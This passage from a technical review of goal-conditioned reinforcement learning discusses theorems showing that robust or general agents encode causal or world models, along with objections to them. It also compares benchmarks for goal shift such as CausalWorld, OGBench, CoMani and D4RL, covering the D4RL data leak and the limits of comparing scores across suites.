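With blue paint the switch comes at the same point, so colour has no influence. If the object is replaced with a hexagon instead of painted, the switch comes at q = 0.5, so shape does. An agent that had learned "pink objects fit" would also switch at 0.5 for pink paint. At q = 0.7 it would be right 42% of the time instead of 58%, so it couldn't have low regret. An agent with regret of up to 0.1 could switch anywhere between about 0.75 and 0.92, which puts the estimate between 0.55 and 0.67. The general proof starts with the variables that directly influence the utility, then moves back to their causes.

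All these changes are to the environment. Richens and Everitt distinguish them from changes to the objective, which their theorem on necessity doesn't cover. Even if the goal is treated as another variable, so that a new p(g) counts as an intervention on it, an agent that copes only with new goals meets a small part of the theorem's condition, because it need not cope with changes such as painted objects or blocked holes. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a policy must contain a causal model to be robust to goal shift.

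### When actions change the environment

The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its utility. This holds when the agent predicts whether an object fits in the hole, but not when it pushes the object in, nor in most of reinforcement learning. Richens and Everitt expected that the assumption mainly simplified the proofs.

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, have since proved that such agents learn a causal model of their environment even when their decisions affect it. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose route affects the traffic it then has to drive through. Ceriscioli and Mohan also apply their result to sequences of decisions with partial observations, but it still concerns agents that adapt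 to changes in their environment.

The same researchers have also studied sufficiency. In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026) consider a planner that has a causal model but doesn't know which intervention has occurred. It keeps a joint estimate of the current state and the intervention, and updates both as observations arrive. They prove that the value function keeps the mathematical form that standard planners for partially observed problems rely on. The planner must still be given the causal model.

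### Agents that reach many goals

A second theorem, from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), does concern goals. It assumes a finite environment that the agent fully observes, with fixed transition probabilities and a way to get from any state to any other. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. A sequence of n such goals has depth n. A compound goal offers a choice between sequences, such as repairing a machine step by step or finding an engineer and reporting the fault.

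For every compound goal of depth at most n, the agent must satisfy

P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) · (highest possible P(success)).

The agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P = P(s'|s,a), with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.007 at depth 10,001. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate at depth 1,001 must still encode this probability to within 0.07. But for a rare event with P = 0.001, the bound for a perfect agent at depth 101 is 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself, so the agent may ignore such events.

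### Finding a probability from the agent's choices

Suppose a lever opens a door with probability 0.7, and the door closes again after each pull. An observer who doesn't know this number gives a robot a choice between two goals:

- raise the left arm, then pull the lever four times, with the door opening at most k times;
- raise the right arm, then pull the lever four times, with the door opening more than k times.

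The robot can't influence the door, so all it can do is choose the likelier option, and the arm it raises reveals its choice.

| k | At most k openings | More than k openings | Best first action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.8% | 99.2% | Right arm |
| 1 | 8.4% | 91.6% | Right arm |
| 2 | 34.8% | 65.2% | Right arm |
| 3 | 76.0% | 24.0% | Left arm |

An optimal robot switches arms at k = 3 only if the door's probability is between 0.61 and 0.84. With 100 pulls, the range narrows to about 0.69 to 0.70. Each pull adds two subgoals, one for pulling the lever and one for the outcome, so accuracy improves with depth. A robot with δ = 0.5 could already switch at k = 2, because 34.8% is more than half of 65.2%, and the range would be wider.

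Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, gets by with much simpler goals. The robot now chooses between r openings in a row and s failures in a row. If it prefers three openings to one failure, but one failure to four openings, then

p³ ≥ 1 − p and p⁴ ≤ 1 − p,

so p lies between 0.68 and 0.72. The error with these goals shrinks roughly as log n / n, compared with 1/√n in the general bound above.

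Cifuentes also extends the original theorem to agents that act at random, as long as δ < 1/2. The limit is needed because a robot that tosses a coin to decide which arm to raise would always achieve at least half of the best success rate, but its choices would reveal nothing about the door.

### Which goal-conditioned policies the theorem covers

Most policies in goal-conditioned learning receive a single state as their goal. In this framework, such a goal has depth one, and at that depth the error bound is infinite. Richens and colleagues prove that for goals due at the next step, even a perfect agent need not encode any transition probability. For example, if all actions had the same effects, every choice would be optimal whatever the probabilities were.

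A goal of reaching a state *eventually* also has depth one and requires little knowledge, because it has no deadline and an agent that moves at random will eventually reach any state in such an environment. Real tests have time limits, which the theorem doesn't model. Cifuentes points out that even the deep goals in the proof allow random movement after the first action, and that a penalty for slowness might make the result false. The lever test therefore measures whether an agent can compare odds, and is little evidence of whether it can find its way around efficiently.

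Competence on the training goals doesn't guarantee that a policy contains a model either, unless those goals include the right compound goals. The proof needs only about n of these for each transition probability. A policy that had mastered them for every transition would contain enough information to plan for any goal, but it could still fail at all other goals. The theorem derives a model from good performance on many goals, so we can't use it to predict from success under p_train how the policy will do under p_test.

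Richens and colleagues tested what happens when an agent is competent only on average. They used random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply, but the recovered probabilities were still fairly accurate. With a maximum goal depth of 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least data to 0.034 for those with the most.

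However, all these agents chose their actions by planning with a learned transition model. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from behaviour when the agent has one. Testing the procedure on agents trained without an explicit model would be more informative.

### A table of transitions is not quite a causal graph

The recovered model gives the probability of each next state after each state and action. That is enough to plan for any goal, but it may leave some causal questions open. Richens and colleagues give an example in which a variable X influences another variable Y within the same time step. The transition probabilities are almost always also compatible with Y influencing X. An agent can reach its goals without knowing which direction is right, but if someone interferes with X directly, it needs to know. They conclude that adapting to new environments requires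 strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals.

The difference is smaller in GRADER's setting, where all arrows in the graph go from one step to the next. If the state is divided into variables and the table covers every combination of their values, one can change a single variable, hold the others fixed, and see which variables change at the next step. This gives the graph, except for influences too weak to distinguish from errors in the table. But the theorem doesn't provide the division into variables, and it doesn't imply that the agent stores anything as compact as a graph.

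The theorem about goals also covers only states the agent can reach. If a robot has only pink hexagons and blue boxes and no way to paint them, a blue hexagon isn't a state of its environment. The robot could rely on colour alone and still satisfy the theorem's condition perfectly. Introducing a blue hexagon at test changes the environment, so the theorem doesn't cover the case that motivated GRADER unless the agent can create the new combination itself.

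### Does the agent really have a model?

*Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects to the phrase "world model" in the 2024 paper's title. The theorem shows that an outsider can reconstruct a causal model by querying the agent, but not that the agent has a separate component that represents the world or uses one to make decisions. A similar limit applies to the 2025 paper's theorem, as that paper notes: it establishes that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model for planning. Part of the disagreement is about terminology. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers apply the term to anything from video generators to policies that contain a model only implicitly.

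Another objection in the post is that the agent unnaturally receives the intervention as an input, when a real agent would have to detect the change through its senses. Richens and Everitt had anticipated this objection, arguing that adapting to a known change is easier than adapting to an unknown one, so the harder task requires any knowledge that the easier one does. This is a good answer for agents that manage the harder task, but few real agents are likely to have low regret under every intervention on every variable.

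A more technical objection concerns steps in the proof where the agent's inputs are hidden, which the 2024 paper counts as a local intervention. According to the post, it isn't one, because setting a variable to a constant would also cut off its influence on the rest of the environment. If so, the theorem needs hidden inputs as an extra condition, and an agent would have to cope with missing observations as well as changes to the environment.

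Partial observation is a bigger problem for the theorem about goals. Cifuentes proves that the theorem holds even if all states look identical to the agent, but only because the goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals refer to observations instead, an optimal agent may not need to know the transition probabilities at all. This applies to a robot that works from camera images and receives its goals as images.

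## What the benchmarks test and how far their scores can be compared

These theorems don't predict how well a given policy will reach a given set of new goals, so researchers have to measure it. Most of the experiments described so far used tasks built for a single paper. CausalWorld, OGBench and CoMani are general-purpose benchmark suites, and each changes something different between training and test.

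### CausalWorld

*CausalWorld* (Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) simulates a three-fingered robot that has to fill a target shape with blocks. Its eight families of tasks range from pushing one block to rebuilding an arbitrary heap. The score is always the fraction of the target's volume that the blocks fill.

The experimenter can set almost any variable, including the goal's position, the blocks' mass and the floor's friction. Each variable has two separate ranges, A for training and B for testing. For example, targets for lifting are 8 to 20 cm high in range A and 20 to 25 cm high in range B. A policy trained entirely in A can be tested with one variable from B and the rest from A, so the cause of any drop in its score is clear. Taking only the target's height from B changes the goal and nothing else, while taking only the block's mass from B changes the dynamics.

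Ahmed and colleagues trained 180 agents with three standard algorithms and defined 12 tests of 200 episodes each. On the pushing task, agents trained with one fixed start and goal could not handle new goals but could handle new starting positions, probably because they had met many block positions by accident while learning to push. Agents trained with varied goals handled different goals well. Agents trained with every variable changing at once learned almost nothing, even after 100 million steps. No agent managed to stack two blocks.

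These results are now mainly of historical interest. *Causal Counterfactuals for Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reused the 12 tests, but *Exploring CausalWorld* (2024) reported no known earlier work that had used CausalWorld mainly to study transfer and training curricula, although transfer was one of the benchmark's main purposes.

### OGBench

*OGBench* has eight types of environment, 85 datasets and six reference methods. Each task has five predefined start-goal pairs, which vary slightly from trial to trial, and the score is the average success rate over the five.

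The datasets for stitching are the most relevant to goal shift. In the mazes, each recording covers at most four cells, and a test may require joining up to eight recordings. For the giant humanoid maze, *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists 10,000 recordings of 400 steps each and test episodes of up to 4,000 steps. In a football task, some recordings show a four-legged ant walking through the maze without a ball, and others show it dribbling a nearby ball. At test, the ant must reach the ball and then dribble it to the goal.

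The same mazes also have datasets of long recordings, but these are only a rough control because the two kinds of dataset differ in more than the pairs they contain. In the giant ant maze, HIQL's success rate was 65% with long recordings and 2% with short ones. In the large ant maze, contrastive learning's rate fell from 83% to 11%. But plain cloning did better with short recordings in the medium ant maze (45% against 29%) and the medium humanoid maze (29% against 8%), possibly because relabelling a short recording produces only nearby goals, which are more informative about a cloned policy's next action.

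Progress on the stitching mazes has been uneven. *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation* (2026) adds a training signal for intermediate progress. *Effect-Driven Skill Abstractions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kilic, Drexel and colleagues, 2026) replaces continuous actions with a small set of learned skills, each defined by where it takes the agent. The table compares these methods with the best reference method for each maze. For the learned skills, it shows the best of four variants. All scores are success rates in percent after training on short recordings.

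| Maze | Best reference method, 2024 | Progress signal, 2026 | Learned skills, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point mass, giant | 50 | – | 55 |
| Ant, large | 67 | 64 | 38 |
| Ant, giant | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| Humanoid, large | 28 | – | 7 |
| Humanoid, giant | 3 | – | 3 |
| Ant from images, large | 28 | 23 | 44 |
| Ant from images, giant | 0 | 0 | 8 |

These scores may not be the highest reported, because papers report different selections of tasks. The choice of baseline also affects how good a method looks. Kilic and colleagues improved results for 97 of 120 combinations of task and method, and in the large ant maze they raised QRL's score from 18% to 38%. But HIQL, which they did not include, had already reached 67% there in 2024.

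Methods now score much higher on other parts of the suite. ReQRL reached 77% in the giant ant maze with long recordings. On the 4 × 4 button puzzle, where each press also toggles the neighbouring buttons, the best reference method scored 26% in 2024 and ARLe scored 88% in 2026. The main remaining difficulty in the mazes is joining many short recordings when the body is hard to control.

### CoMani

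*GraphPoint* (Luo and Wang, September 2026) introduces CoMani, a suite that tests whether a simulated robot arm can recombine familiar objects, relations and actions. The goals are instructions such as "put the bowl to the right of the plate". The policies learn by imitation from 50 demonstrations per task.

The first part combines three objects, three targets and two relations, "on" and "to the right of", into 18 tasks, with 12 used for training and six held out. The second part has ten tasks that vary the action (putting, sweeping or rotating), with three held out. A trial there counts as a success only if the robot uses the requested action, so lifting a bowl into place fails if the instruction was to sweep it. The table gives success rates in percent, from 30 trials per task.

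| Method | Familiar relations | Held-out relations | Familiar actions | Held-out actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GraphPoint | 96.4 | 80.0 | 90.5 | 68.9 |
| π0.5, a large pretrained policy | 91.1 | 48.3 | 97.6 | 57.8 |
| DP3, which uses 3D scene points | 73.6 | 57.2 | 83.3 | 60.0 |
| CbF, which uses scene graphs | 46.1 | 2.8 | 90.5 | 48.9 |
| Point Policy | 21.4 | 15.0 | 80.5 | 4.4 |

GraphPoint, Luo and Wang's own method, represents the gripper, the object and the target as separate sets of points, with positions relative to the gripper. When it used absolute positions instead, its score on held-out relations dropped from 80.0% to 25.0%, while its score on familiar relations barely changed.

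The first part tests whether a policy still works when correlations from training are broken. Six of the nine object-target pairs occur with only one relation in training, and the other three occur with both. A policy that ignores the words "on" and "right" could therefore score up to 75% on the familiar tasks, by solving all six tasks from the first group and half of the six from the second. It would score 0% on the held-out tasks. A version of GraphPoint without the words for action and relation came fairly close to this pattern, scoring 60.3% on the familiar tasks and 8.3% on the held-out ones.

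The test of held-out actions has only three tasks, so a single task can decide the ranking. GraphPoint leads because of its result on one of them, rotating a packet of cream cheese, when the robot had rotated only a stove knob in training. GraphPoint succeeded 77% of the time on this task, and every other method scored 0%. On the other two tasks, which recombine familiar actions and objects, GraphPoint averaged 65%, behind DP3 at 90%, π0.5 at 87% and CbF at 73%.

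The third part chains three instructions. GraphPoint completed all three steps in 51% of trials when the simulator signaled the end of each step, and in 38% when it had to detect this itself. None of the other four methods completed more than one step. π0.5 almost always completed the first step and then failed the second, even when both were familiar. Every demonstration covers a single step, so the robot has to start each later step from a situation that the demonstrations don't show. This part therefore tests unfamiliar starting states as well as new goals.

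### The leak in D4RL

D4RL, an older collection of datasets for offline reinforcement learning, includes maze tasks that were meant to test stitching. Cloning methods did very well on them, which some researchers took as evidence that cloning can stitch. But Ghugare and colleagues checked the data and found that most of the start-goal pairs used for testing were already in the training distribution.

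The leak came from how the data were collected. The recorded agent travelled from one starting region to a goal in one of several goal regions, and the tests drew their starts and goals from similar regions, so a policy could succeed by copying a single recording.

The recordings had a second flaw, which a search for repeated pairs would miss. In the top corridor of the U-shaped maze, for instance, the recorded agent always moved right, so a policy could choose the correct action there without using the goal. Ghugare and colleagues fixed the first problem in their replacement datasets by confining each policy to its own region, and the second by randomising the starts and goals so that the agent travelled along corridors in both directions.

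### What makes a test of goal shift valid

A valid test needs goals that the agent can reach. If the data contain no path to a goal, even in separate segments that could be joined, every offline method fails and the score doesn't measure generalisation. A score of zero could mean that a goal is impossible or only that it is hard. All six reference methods scored 0% in the giant ant maze with images and short recordings, and only a later result of 8% showed that some of its goals were reachable. An expert or a planner with access to the simulator can check in advance whether goals are reachable.

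A test on held-out goals also needs a control on familiar ones. In CoMani, the imitation method ACT succeeded on 7% of held-out relations but only 20% of familiar ones. Luo and Wang point out that such a low score mostly reflects skills the policy never learned.

New goals may also be harder than familiar ones, so a second policy trained on the test goals is a useful comparison. Suppose a policy succeeds on 90% of familiar goals and 60% of new ones, and an otherwise identical policy trained on the new goals reaches 65%. Lack of practice on the new goals then accounts for only five points of the 30-point drop. Tangri and colleagues included a control of this kind when they trained agents on one quadrant of the workspace and tested them on all four.

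Held-out pairs must be absent from the data, including the pairs that relabelling creates. For a fixed dataset, researchers can check this by searching for a recording that passes close to the test start and later close to the test goal. A dataset of 5,000 recordings with 200 steps each contains about 100 million pairs of an earlier and a later state, which a computer can search easily. The design of *OGBench*'s stitching mazes keeps the longer trips out of the data, since a recording that covers four cells can't contain a start and a goal ten cells apart.

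Guaranteeing that test goals are absent from training is harder when the agent collects its own data. In CausalWorld, range A for the block's position ends 11 cm from the centre, but an agent can push the block further during training. Hindsight relabelling would then turn positions from range B into training goals.

*AnyGoal* (2026) tests whether world models generalise beyond the goal-directed recordings they trained on. It has eight variants of four existing tasks, with 400 episodes each. For each variant, three checks confirm that the individual factors are familiar, and a further measure estimates how much the combinations of states and actions overlap with the training data. Low overlap shows that the combinations are rare even though their parts are not.

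To measure the effect of new goals, an experiment should keep the starts and the dynamics the same in training and testing. *Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation* (2026) extends *OGBench* with random maze layouts, which is useful for studying transfer, but new walls change the results of the agent's actions as well as the route to the goal. Training on the test dynamics doesn't always give the best test score, either. *The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2024) compared agents on 60 variations of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. In several cases, agents trained without noise and tested with it did better than agents trained and tested with noise. If an experiment changes both goals and dynamics, scores could therefore drop only slightly even when the new goals alone would cause a large drop.

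The flaw in the D4RL corridors suggests another control, a policy that does not receive the goal. If it scores nearly as well as the goal-conditioned policy, the test does not measure how well a policy uses the goal.

### The suites side by side

| Suite | Kind of shift | Training goals → test goals | Score | What else changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GOAT's robot tasks | New region | One side or height range → beyond it | Success rate | Starting position in 8 of 17 tasks |
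| Distance tests with ant and humanoid | Greater distance | Up to 10 m → up to 50 m | Success rate and η | Start-goal pairs |
| Mazes by Ghugare and colleagues | New pairing | Within one region → between regions | Success rate | Often the distance |
| Box-moving grid | New pairing | Adjacent quarter → diagonal quarter, or one more box to move | Success rate | Number of steps; sometimes unfamiliar arrangements |
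| GRADER's Stack, Unlock and Crash | Broken correlation; more parts | Linked features → mixed; few parts → more | Average reward | Starting layout in Unlock and Crash; number of steps |
| Chemistry | Broken correlation | One colour for all nodes → random colours | Success rate | Number of nodes (10 for familiar goals, 5 for shifted) |
| Cube tasks | More parts | 3 cubes → up to 6 | Share of trials with every cube placed | Number of steps; crowding |
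| CausalWorld | Mainly new region | Range A → range B | Share of target volume filled | Whatever the experimenter chooses |
| D4RL mazes | Little or none | Similar regions in both | Success rate | – |
| OGBench stitching mazes | New pairing and greater distance | Trips of up to 4 cells → trips across the maze | Success rate over 5 pairs | – |
| CoMani | Broken correlation | 19 familiar tasks → 9 new combinations and 6 sequences | Success rate, sometimes only with the requested action | Starting states within sequences |
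| AnyGoal | New combinations | Goal-directed recordings → combinations rare in them | Performance of world models | Contact between objects in some variants |

Few of these suites change only the goal. In GRADER's tests of broken correlations, for example, only Stack does, while Unlock and Crash also test unfamiliar starting states.

### Why a drop in one suite can't be set against a drop in another

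The benchmarks report scores in different units. A 20-point drop could mean 20 more failures per 100 trials, 20 percentage points less of the target filled, or a fall in a reward whose scale depends on the task. Within CausalWorld, the same placement error lowers the score more when the blocks are smaller. A block placed 1 cm off along one side fills 82% of a 5.5 cm target but 89% of a 9.5 cm one. Range B has the larger blocks, so an equally accurate robot would score higher there.

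There is also no common unit for the size of a shift. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the difficulty labels in other robustness benchmarks describe settings of one environment, not a common degree of shift. The shift term in Yang and colleagues' bound doesn't provide a common unit either, because once the training and test pairs don't overlap, it has the same value whether the new goals are a centimetre or a kilometre from the training goals.

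The size of a drop also depends on the policy's starting score. On CoMani's relations, π0.5 lost 43 points and Point Policy only 6, yet π0.5 still succeeded three times as often on the held-out tasks. Ratios can mislead in the same way, since Point Policy kept 70% of its score and π0.5 kept 53%. Papers should therefore report scores on both training and new goals. The score on new goals matters most to readers who need a policy for such goals.

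Even results on the same task in the same suite may not be comparable:

- Lawson and colleagues re-collected the point-maze recordings because the agent in the originals often sat idle at its goal. They say that existing methods did about as well or slightly better on the new data, but GCIQL scored 74% in the medium maze, compared with 21% in *OGBench*.
- *ReBRAC-v2* (2026) uses a version of the suite in which each policy trains for one fixed goal, so no goal shift is involved. *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (2026) uses this version too, partly with a larger dataset that the suite's creators never released.
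- For the large point maze, *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) gives QRL a success rate of 7%, while *OGBench* gives 86% with long recordings. The two papers nearly agree on several other methods, so the gap probably comes from how each team set up QRL.

The safest comparison is between methods that one team ran on the same data and tests. To compare *shifts*, researchers would also need to hold the environment and the score fixed. *ControlledShifts* (2026) does this for trajectory prediction by splitting one collection of data in several ways and scoring every split by the same rules. Researchers could do the same for goals by taking one set of cube tasks and holding out, in turn, a region, a range of distances, certain pairings, and certain combinations of colour and position. Each split would still need its own policy trained on the test goals,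 because some splits have harder test goals than others.

### Shifts without a widely used benchmark

Only new pairings and greater distances have a widely used benchmark, and *OGBench*'s mazes test the two together. The GOAT tasks, which few later papers have adopted, and CausalWorld's ranges test new regions. Tests with more objects exist, but each uses its own tasks. CoMani is a promising start on broken correlations, but it is only a few months old and covers imitation from instructions. Its scenes contain the objects needed for both relations, so it doesn't test the harder case in which the agent has never encountered a blue hexagon.

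If papers publish the score for each goal, researchers can calculate the effect of a change in the proportions of goals, so testing it hardly requires a new benchmark. In the large point maze, *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* reports that the value-learning method IVL reached the five test goals 94%, 0%, 100%, 3% and 44% of the time, an average of 48%. The average would be 68% if half of all requests were for the third goal and the rest were spread evenly over the other four, and 30% if half were for the second goal instead.
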